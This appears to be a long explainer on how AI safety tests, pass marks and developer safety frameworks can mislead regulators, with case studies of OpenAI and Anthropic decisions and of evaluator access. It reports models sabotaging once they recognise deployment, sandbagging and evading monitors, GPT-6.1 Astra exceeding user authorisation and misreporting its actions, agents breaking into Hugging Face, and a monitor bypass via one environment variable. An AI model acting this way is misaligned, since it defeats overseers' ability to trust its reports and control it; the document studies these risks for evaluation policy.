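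The developer can do better with a test that passes every safe model and 3 in 7 of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 models, 30 safe and 30 unsafe models pass. A model that passes is therefore 50% likely to be safe, which is enough for the regulator to approve it. This test doubles the developer's approval rate to 60%, even though the regulator knows how the test works and why the developer chose it.

| Test | Safe models that pass (of 30) | Unsafe models that pass (of 70) | Chance that a passing model is safe |
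|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the truth | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Developer's best, with a bar of 50% | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Developer's best, with a bar of 90% | 30 | 3.3 | 90% |

In general, if a share *p* of models is safe and the regulator's bar is a higher share *t*, the developer's best test passes a share *p*/*t* of all models. It can't pass more, because at least a share *t* of the models that pass must be safe, and only a share *p* of all models is. A higher bar therefore leaves the developer less room to get unsafe models approved. If 30% of models are safe and the bar is 90%, the developer can get at most 33% approved (0.3/0.9), compared with 30% under a test that reveals the truth.

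At the 50% bar, the test does not make the regulator's decisions more accurate. If the regulator rejected all 100 models without a test, it would be right about the 70 unsafe ones. With the test, it is right about the 40 models it rejects and half of the 60 it approves, which is also 70. Only unsafe models fail, so a failure shows that a model is unsafe, but a pass raises the chance that a model is safe only to 50%, just enough for approval. The developer gets all the benefit of testing, because the number of approved models rises from zero to 60.

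Ordinary choices about test conditions can have a similar effect, though a real developer wouldn't calculate these proportions. For example, a test might count a model as safe if it fails to break into a simulated network. A harmless model will pass with any budget, but a dangerous one may also pass if its budget is too small, as AISI's results on The Last Ones showed. Cutting the budget therefore lets more dangerous models pass without making any harmless ones fail.

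The theory also predicts that a developer will prefer not to test at all when the regulator would approve its models anyway. If 60% of models were safe and the bar were still 50%, the regulator would approve every model without a test, and an informative test could only reduce the developer's approvals. A trusted developer may therefore have less reason to run a thorough test than one whose models people doubt.

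### What the model assumes

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the developer and the regulator start with the same beliefs about how likely an AI system is to be safe. The regulator sees the design of the test, and the developer can neither hide nor distort the result. The developer can choose any test, including one that fully reveals whether the system is safe.

Some of these assumptions matter less than they seem to. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, points out that if no test can reveal the whole truth, the theory still applies to what the best possible test could reveal. Running a second test after seeing the first result doesn't change the analysis either, because the developer could have planned both tests as one. It may not matter if the designer already knows the answer. A school knows how able its students are, but if its grading policy is public and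 covers many students, employers can still interpret the grades correctly. A developer that applied the same published test to every model would be in a similar position, but one that picked a new test for each model after seeing how the model behaves would not.

*Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) drops the assumption that both sides start with the same beliefs. One of its examples is a pharmaceutical company that chooses which initial animal tests to perform. This version may be closer to AI evaluation, because developers and regulators can disagree beforehand about how dangerous AI models are.

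The ban on hiding results is harder to do without. American law requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused. This game doesn't describe a developer that can quietly drop a bad result. Such a developer can both choose a generous test and select which results to report.

It matters even more that the regulator knows the test's design. Suppose it believes that 3 in 7 unsafe models pass when in fact 5 in 7 do. Then 80 of the 100 models pass, and only 30 of those 80, or 37.5%, are safe. The regulator approves all 80, although it would have rejected every one if it had known the true rate. If it believed that only safe models could pass, the developer could use a test that every model passes and win approval for all 100. In both cases, the statement "our model passed" would be true.

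If a suspicious regulator can't learn anything about the test and assumes the worst, a pass gives it no information, and it goes back to rejecting every model, including the 30 safe ones. Developers with safe models therefore have their own reason to want the test's design made public.

The economics paper *Test Design Under Falsification* (2022), by Eduardo Perez-Richet and Vasiliki Skreta, models a test designed by a decision-maker and taken by an agent who wants approval and can secretly alter the test's inputs, at a cost. The decision-maker does best by setting a stricter standard than the one they care about, and by giving agents who fall short some chance of approval to reduce their incentive to cheat. Agents who meet the real standard falsify a little to clear the stricter one. Submitting a specially tuned version of a model to a leaderboard is a fairly close parallel in AI, and it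 suggests that controlling the questions isn't enough if someone else controls which version of the model answers them.

### When the model itself responds to the test

The discussion so far has treated only the developer as acting strategically. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, consider an AI system that adapts to being tested. They assume only that it behaves as if it were pursuing a goal, not that it is conscious or has real desires.

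In the paper's example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it only if it writes no code with a security hole in those tests. After release, people will use it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance the assistant is misaligned, meaning it prefers to insert security holes once it is in use.

If a misaligned assistant sabotaged a random 1% of tasks, it would almost never get through 1,000 tests without sabotaging one. A clean record would bring the odds that it was misaligned below 1 in 20,000. But if it can recognise tests, it can behave perfectly in all of them and sabotage everything afterwards. The company would then learn nothing from the clean record about how the assistant will behave in use.

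Suppose instead that the assistant can't tell tests from real work at all. In the simplest case, where it gains nothing from behaving well, its best strategy is to sabotage about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test. If it passes, it would insert about ten security holes over 10,000 uses. The tests catch most misaligned assistants and limit the damage from the rest, but a clean record only lowers the chance of misalignment from 50% to about 27%, far above the 1 in 20,000 from the simple calculation.

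More testing doesn't always help. If real work sometimes contains an unmistakable sign that it is real, and tests never do, a misaligned assistant could behave well until it saw such a sign. That assistant would pass a million tests as easily as a thousand. The developer could accurately report a million clean runs, and readers would reasonably but wrongly be reassured by the number.

Kovařík and colleagues call their models basic illustrations and warn against treating results about a model as results about the world. They also assume in their examples that the evaluator notices every security hole in testing, and they show that an assistant will prefer harm that the evaluator can't detect. The examples don't undermine every kind of test, since solving a hard problem still shows ability, whatever the assistant's goals.

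### Why silence doesn't give the developer away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the classic argument that selective reporting can't work for long. If a seller knows the quality of its product and can prove it, and can stay silent but can't lie, buyers will read its silence as bad news.

If developers' scores on a test were equally likely to be 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and no one published, readers would assume that each developer had scored the average, 55. Developers with 60 or more would gain by publishing, and once they did, readers would know that the rest had 50 or less, with an average of 30. Those with 40 and 50 would then publish, which would lower the average again. This would continue until only developers with 10 stayed silent, and readers could infer their score from their silence.

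The argument fails when readers don't know who ran the test. Suppose half of the developers never ran it, and their models are as good on average as everyone else's. A silent developer may then have a bad score or no score at all. Readers who work through the same steps settle on an estimate of about 46 for a silent developer, so those with scores of 10, 20, 30 or 40 do better by saying nothing. Four in ten results stay hidden even though readers reason perfectly. This example also assumes that everyone has heard of the test. If a developer writes a test internally and never mentions it, readers don't know that a result could be missing.

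Kamenica describes a case in which someone publicly chooses how much to find out, learns the answer in private, and then decides which provable results to reveal. The outcome is the same as if they couldn't hide anything. If this carries over to AI, a public list of planned tests would remove most of what a developer gains from selective reporting, even without a duty to publish the results. The developer could still list only tests that a bad model could pass.

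### What developers' reports contain

Readers of actual reports often lack even basic information. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, studied a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer reran the rival models in a single setup for only 8 of the reports, and copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports for 22. Only 8 reports included any evaluation by an outside party.

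A developer can mislead readers even when it copies another model's scores correctly. For example, a developer whose model scored 60% on CORE-Bench in a good harness could print that result beside the 42% that Opus 4.5 scored in CORE-Agent, omit Opus 4.5's 78% in Claude Code, and appear to be far ahead. Sometimes a developer has to copy scores because it can't run the other model, and Türkoğlu asks only that reports mark copied scores. Repeated training runs would show how much of a model's lead might be due to chance, but none of the 26 reports from 2024 or later described more than one training run. For a large model, a second full run may cost too much.

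The sample leaves out closed models such as GPT and Claude. It also leaves out open models whose documentation links to no paper, and these are probably described even less well. Two AI models did the coding, and a third settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that the passages the models quoted exist, but no human checked the models' interpretations. The first two models agreed fairly well on the items about rerun models, copied scores and outside evaluation.

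A much larger collection of results shows how rarely anyone checks a score. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations reported on the same measure, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Those cases come from the few pairs that more than one party tested, so the rate may differ elsewhere. The differences may also have innocent causes, such as a different prompt or harness.

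Readers usually can't find the cause, because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the maximum length of an answer. Where Reuel and colleagues could compare a developer's report with an outside party's, 0.0% of these fields were filled in for the developers' reports and 16.6% for the outside parties'. The researchers drew on a shared repository of results, so some settings may appear in the original documents but not in the repository, though this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

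One proposed remedy is a common standard for what a report must contain. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote one in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for reports on benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and included a three-page template for developers to fill in.

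STREAM asks developers to report much of what the regulator in the persuasion example needs to know. This includes the exact version tested, the safeguards that were active, how the evaluators tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how they graded the answers. It also includes the number of runs and the uncertainty, which make it harder to pass off one lucky run as typical. Before interpreting the results, the developer should state which scores would show that the model has a dangerous ability and which would rule it out. It should also say what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong, and whether it wrote this down in advance.

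Some of these details could help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show those details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body.

The standard covers how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A developer could meet every requirement with a test that most dangerous models would pass, though an expert reading the report would have a fair chance of noticing. The standard does less to expose selective reporting. McCaslin and colleagues mention companies that test many variants or report only results with the safeguards switched on, but their summary checklist has no item for tests the developer ran but did not report. Such an item would be easy to add but hard to enforce, because a developer that tests a model on its own computers usually has the only record. Arena, by contrast,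 knows how many variants each company has submitted because it ran the tests itself.

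## Who decides where the pass mark lies?

A score counts as a pass or a fail only when somebody compares it with a pass mark. The persuasion example used pass marks of 50% and 90%, and neither came from the test. The right pass mark depends on how bad it would be to approve a dangerous model compared with refusing a safe one.

Let *a* be the cost of a wrong approval, *r* the cost of a wrong refusal, and *p* the probability that the model is safe, given everything the test showed. Approval is a mistake only if the model is unsafe, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*a*. Refusal is a mistake only if the model is safe, so its expected cost is *pr*. Approval is the better choice when *pr* is greater than (1 − *p*)*a*, which rearranges to:

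*p* > *a*/(*a* + *r*)

The pass mark depends only on how bad a wrong approval is relative to a wrong refusal. If a wrong refusal is four times as bad as a wrong approval, the model needs to be at least 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, likely to be safe. If a wrong approval is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, it needs to be at least 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, likely to be safe. Two people who agree that a model is 60% likely to be safe can therefore disagree about releasing it, even though both have read the test correctly.

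So whoever weighs the harm from wrong approvals against the harm from wrong refusals sets the bar, and people tend to give most weight to the harm they would bear themselves. If a wrong approval does nine times as much harm as a wrong refusal, but the developer would bear only a ninth of the harm from a wrong approval and all of the harm from a wrong refusal, its own bar would be 50% instead of 90%. A government can err in the other direction, because an official who would be blamed for a disaster, but not for a useful product that never appeared, has a reason to set the bar too high.

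The formula leaves out some options, such as releasing a model to a few customers or delaying it to add safeguards. It also sets a minimum probability that the model is safe, whereas a test produces a score. To convert one into the other, an evaluator needs to know how often models with a given score turn out to be safe. If 75% of the models that scored 70 had proved safe, and 90% of those that scored 80, then a 90% minimum would mean a pass mark of 80. No such record exists for catastrophic risks from AI, so someone has to choose the pass mark by judgement.

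### How examination boards do it

Examination boards also have to turn a score into a pass or fail, and many use the Angoff method, named after William Angoff, an American psychologist who described it in 1971. The board asks a panel of experts to imagine a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass. Each expert estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The board averages the estimates for each question and adds up the averages to get the pass mark.

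Here is an invented exam with three questions and three experts:

| Question | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easy) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 (medium) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 (hard) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | **1.8** |

The cut score is 1.8 out of 3, so a candidate needs two correct answers. On a 100-question exam with the same mix, it would be 60. Expert 2 alone would have set it at about 67 and Expert 3 at about 53. Because experts differ like this, boards use a panel and often let its members discuss and revise their estimates. A medical board that worries more about passing incompetent doctors than about turning away competent ones can then raise the cut score, weighing the harms of the two errors as the formula does.

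The method still relies on judgement, but the exam candidates don't do the judging, and a candidate who fails can't ask the judges to reconsider what "borderline" means. It also matters when the standard is set. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), in standard risk management an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses any particular risk.

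A panel of security experts could try this with AI by imagining a model only just able to carry out a serious cyberattack and estimating how many of a test's tasks it would solve. They would have much less experience to draw on than a panel of doctors, who have all met borderline students.

### Who writes the thresholds and who applies them

The companies that develop the most advanced AI models usually set the pass mark for their own models. They set it in a safety framework, a published policy on which abilities the company would consider dangerous and what it would do about them. Twelve companies published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic's framework scored highest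 at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, so a careless company with a detailed document would outscore a careful one with a brief document. The standard is also deliberately high for such a young industry. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, so many of the promises missing from one company's document have already been made by another. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

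No company described how it had decided how much risk to accept, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside advice on the question. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. This gives some idea of *a* in the formula. But no company, including OpenAI, states what probability of such harm it would tolerate, so readers can't work out any company's pass mark.

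The thresholds for dangerous abilities are also often vague. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantifying them, and several use phrases like "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help is meaningful. OpenAI is more exact about AI that improves itself. Its threshold is reached when AI makes an advance as large as the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time such an advance took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. No company gives a figure for its safeguards against misuse, such as the highest acceptable success rate for jailbreaks.

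Executives normally decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether to release it. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, then the company's leadership decides. A board committee can look into the decision, and the board can reverse it. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision and shared it with the board and a separate trust. Of the twelve companies scored, ten got at least 50% for a clear decision procedure, but none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

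### Who can change them

A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July, the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework in August had no such thresholds, and it also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test xAI's safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification that would let an outsider rule out Grok 4's results as the reason for the change, though the timing doesn't prove that they were.

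Google DeepMind made a subtler change to its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but the next refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". An outsider with enough data could check whether progress had doubled, but would need the company to explain what it means by "substantially".

Companies have good reasons to revise their frameworks. They wrote the first ones for models that didn't exist yet, and some thresholds were bound to be badly set. Stelling and colleagues want companies to publish a log of changes with reasons, so that readers can tell whether a change fixes a mistake or weakens a commitment. Anthropic came closer to this in February 2026, when it gave up its promise to pause development unilaterally and published a long explanation. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic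 revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Anthropic blamed the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation. The revised framework also introduced outside review of the company's risk reports.

Even a documented change can be hard to notice. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without fully defining the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise, and that the company had defined the abilities that would require the fourth level. The main list of changes on its website omitted the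 promise's removal, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page showed it.

Several companies also allow themselves to relax their requirements if a competitor behaves badly. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though AINews reports that OpenAI would first check that the situation had changed. The cost formula gives such clauses some support. If criminals can already use a rival's equally dangerous model, releasing another one adds less harm. If this lowers *a* from nine times *r* to three times *r*, the bar falls from 90% to 75%. But the next company can treat this release as a reason to lower its own bar, until every company has a weaker standard than any of them would have chosen alone.

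### OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its then-unreleased model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was expanding its tests and pausing internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* describes Critical as the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework.

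A model can reach this level in two ways. It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, explains why the company decided that Astra had crossed the line. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by human experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file.

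OpenAI handled this part well. It had set the threshold in advance, and it gave its own product the most serious rating, although this delayed the release and was bound to worry customers. It also began restricting work on the model when it only suspected a problem. An outside body would probably have taken longer to find out, since the evidence came from OpenAI's internal tests of an unreleased model. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered the pause a positive sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her argument that companies should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards.

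The threshold caused only part of the delay. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after other OpenAI models taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

Besides rating the model, OpenAI had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough for a model this capable, and the pass mark for that was much less clear. In the version of the framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, OpenAI described in detail the security that a model rated "High" would need, but not the security for one rated "Critical". The company worked out stricter requirements for its training systems while the larger runs were on hold, so it was still writing part of the standard when it already had a model that needed it.

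For misuse, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often an attacker can try and how much the other safeguards catch, including software that screens conversations and stricter limits for suspicious accounts. OpenAI judged that the safeguards together sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It gave no minimum refusal rate, so nobody outside the company could tell whether 85% would also have been enough.

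OpenAI released the model on 3 September and at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work. Restricting access reduces the harm from a wrong approval, because fewer people can misuse the most dangerous abilities. It also reduces the harm from making everyone else wait. It is often better than either option in the formula.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI monitors. When researchers told it to do badly on a test, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage that researchers had requested. But OpenAI pointed out that these results came mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.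 A company more concerned about wrongly approving a model could have accepted all of this evidence and still delayed approval.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI failed one of its own models. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within the scope of what users had authorised and on telling them accurately what it had done. It had improved in other ways, such as being less likely to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

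This is the best evidence of the three that a pass mark that a company sets for itself can stop a release. OpenAI cancelled the launch without an order from any outside body, even though the model was finished and better at some things customers wanted, the launch date was set, and a developer conference was about to begin.

The formula may explain why the mark held in this case. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did endangers the customer who pays for it. OpenAI would therefore have suffered much of the harm from a wrong approval itself, through lost business and damaged trust. A developer has less to lose when a model harms people who have never dealt with the company, such as patients at a hospital that a criminal attacks with the model's help. A company's strictness about risks to its customers is therefore only weak evidence that it will be as strict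 about risks to other people.

Outsiders also know very little about the mark that GPT-6.1 missed. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original account did not identify. Without knowing the tests and the required scores, readers can't tell whether it missed narrowly or badly, or whether earlier models would have met the same standard. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Jain spoke of a "trade-off" in safety and alignment. If OpenAI made that trade-off differently for the next model, customers would see only that it had passed.

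### Anthropic declares its threshold met

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is two years of progress in one. The company doesn't have to stop when it reaches this threshold, but according to Rodriguez, it plans by then to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. If it declared the threshold met too late, it would go without these protections when its policy calls for them.

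Anthropic assesses this risk in reports that it expects to publish every three to six months. In the first, in February 2026, it based its case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of this kind mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR reviewed the argument at Anthropic's invitation. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

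Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) says Anthropic reported in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, but that it did not believe AI had yet doubled the pace. METR's review of that report, published in November, concluded that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. METR's separate investigation inside the company estimated the speed-up in October at about twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3, so timing may explain some of the gap. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared the findings with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

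In an amended prospectus for investors on 10 November, Anthropic announced its own decision that it met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". One day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic's policy covers a speed-up the company expects as well as one it has observed.

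Anthropic's threshold is more precise than most, but it was still unclear whether the company had crossed it, because METR's best estimate was almost exactly at the threshold and the range extended well to either side. Somebody had to decide what to do when there was perhaps an even chance that the company had crossed it. If going without the extra protections would be much worse than adopting them too early, it is sensible to act before the evidence is conclusive, and Anthropic did this in November by counting expected progress. Waiting for a measured doubling could have left the company unprepared when it reached the threshold.

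But the same discretion had let Anthropic reach the opposite conclusion in August, when it already knew more about its own research than anyone else did. Outside scrutiny may have helped change its position. On 5 November, the day METR published its findings, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of them matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, and the declaration followed five days later. Anthropic may already have been changing its position, since it had warned in the previous version of its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

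METR's role was to investigate and disagree publicly, but it had no power to declare the threshold met. It had good evidence for disagreeing only because Anthropic had let it see internal data.

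## What does a developer know that an outside evaluator does not?

An outside evaluator with nothing but a finished model can give it tasks and study what comes back. The developer can do that too, but it also knows how it made the model, what went wrong during training and what its own staff use the model for. Some questions about safety depend on this extra knowledge:

| What the developer has | A question that depends on it |
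|---|---|
| Training data | Did the model see the test questions, or close copies, before the test? |
| Earlier versions | Did a dangerous tendency appear during training and later disappear from view? |
| Internal test results | Has the model failed other tests that nobody has published? |
| Reasoning traces (the text in which a model works through a problem before answering) | Did the model behave well because it suspected a test? |
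| Internal workings | Did it suspect a test without writing this down? |
| Safeguards | Did the model itself refuse a dangerous request, or did a separate filter block it? |
| Use inside the company | Would anyone notice if the company's own AI agents exceeded their permissions? |

Outside evaluators can sometimes guess part of what a developer knows about its model's training data. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of ten recent ones. GPT-4 had probably memorised the older problems, but only OpenAI could confirm this by checking the training data.

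A developer can also answer a question without sharing the evidence. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. This assurance was useful only if OpenAI's tests were good, and METR couldn't judge that from the assurance alone.

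An outside evaluator may not be testing the same model that the public gets. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR received an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. Before the release, only Anthropic could compare the two.

The risks of a developer's internal use of AI are especially hard to study from outside because they depend on software that outsiders never touch. In March 2026, a METR employee looked for weaknesses in the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one flaw this work revealed. Changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read when they run, made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw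 "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and an evaluator who tested only the model could have missed it.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out which tests each level of access allows. With black-box access, an evaluator can run test questions, write attacks by hand and use software to try many variations on an attack. Rare failures are easy to miss this way. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts on average, an evaluator who tries 10,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it.

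Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. If the harmful answer is a single word, the evaluator can read off how likely it is without waiting for it to appear. Attack software can also use these probabilities by keeping any change to the prompt that makes the harmful answer slightly more likely.

White-box access covers the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a particular prompt. An evaluator can use these to calculate which changes to a prompt would do most to produce a harmful answer, instead of trying them one by one. Activations may also reveal information missing from the model's output, such as signs that it has identified the prompt as a possible test. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model, which means training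 it further on a small set of examples. If a model that refused to help with cyberattacks becomes good at them after a little fine-tuning, it probably had most of the ability already.

A developer knows what its model was trained on and what its internal tests found, which an outside evaluator can't learn even from full access to the model. Casper and colleagues call access to this kind of information outside-the-box access. It helps evaluators choose better tests. For example, an evaluator who knows that the training data contained a lot of virology would know to test the model on it.

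Charnock and colleagues updated the scheme in January 2026. Their black-box level can include raw reasoning traces, earlier versions, the option to switch off filters, and a "helpful-only" model that the developer never trained to refuse. An evaluator with all of these and one who tests the ordinary commercial product both have black-box access, though the first can learn far more. Charnock and colleagues also class fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, whereas Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. A report that gives only the access level therefore leaves readers unsure what the evaluator could do.

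Charnock and colleagues also propose three levels that combine access to the model with information about it. AL1 pairs black-box access with basic facts, such as the model's tools and standing instructions, and might be enough for a minor update. AL2 adds grey-box access and a description of the developer's own test methods, which would suit a model that is much more capable than the last. AL3 includes white-box access, full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data, for cases where the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation.

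The biggest change since 2024 is that some evaluators now work inside AI developers. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four such evaluators. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the company as offering earlier versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

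Black-box tests still have advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they show how a system behaves, work on any kind of model and carry less risk of leaks. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. A model's answers are enough for many tests of ability, since a working attack, for example, is dangerous however the model arrived at it. The answers are much less adequate when a model might behave differently outside the test.

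### Why the final version may be too late

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, argued in September 2026 that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) had quoted Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, making a similar point: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

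Apollo Research also worries about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer doesn't want. Its paper *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a finished model can hide its scheming only if it chooses well when to misbehave and nobody can follow its reasoning. An earlier version might be clumsier or state its aims openly, and later training could then remove these visible signs without removing the goal.

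Apollo therefore wants outsiders to test versions from different points in training, inspect the training data, and review the developer's decisions along the way. Suppose a developer notices alarming passages in a model's reasoning and responds by training it on examples of nicer reasoning. Each response may be sensible, but after enough rounds the developer has in effect trained the model to write reassuring reasoning, whether or not its behaviour has changed. The final version would look better on every test that relies on reading its reasoning, and only a record of the developer's decisions would show why.

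This work could run alongside training, so it need not delay a release. But Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect in earlier versions. Nobody has seen a scheming model emerge in ordinary training, so nobody knows whether the proposed tests would find one. Apollo also intends to carry out such assessments itself. The Hugging Face incident is better evidence for early testing because it doesn't depend on scheming. It shows that harm can occur before release, but not that an outside evaluator would have predicted this attack.

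### When the model suspects a test

Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately do badly, when high scores might lead the developer to remove some of the model's knowledge or block its release. OpenAI reports that the model still scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a third. But when Apollo read the reasoning traces, it found at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples and 0% of those in the comparison condition, so the incentive to sandbag probably caused the suspicion.

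The scores alone show that GPT-5.5 could answer the questions and didn't sandbag here, but not whether it would have sandbagged if it had suspected nothing. Apollo could see this problem only because OpenAI had shared the reasoning traces, as it has done with Apollo and METR since GPT-5.

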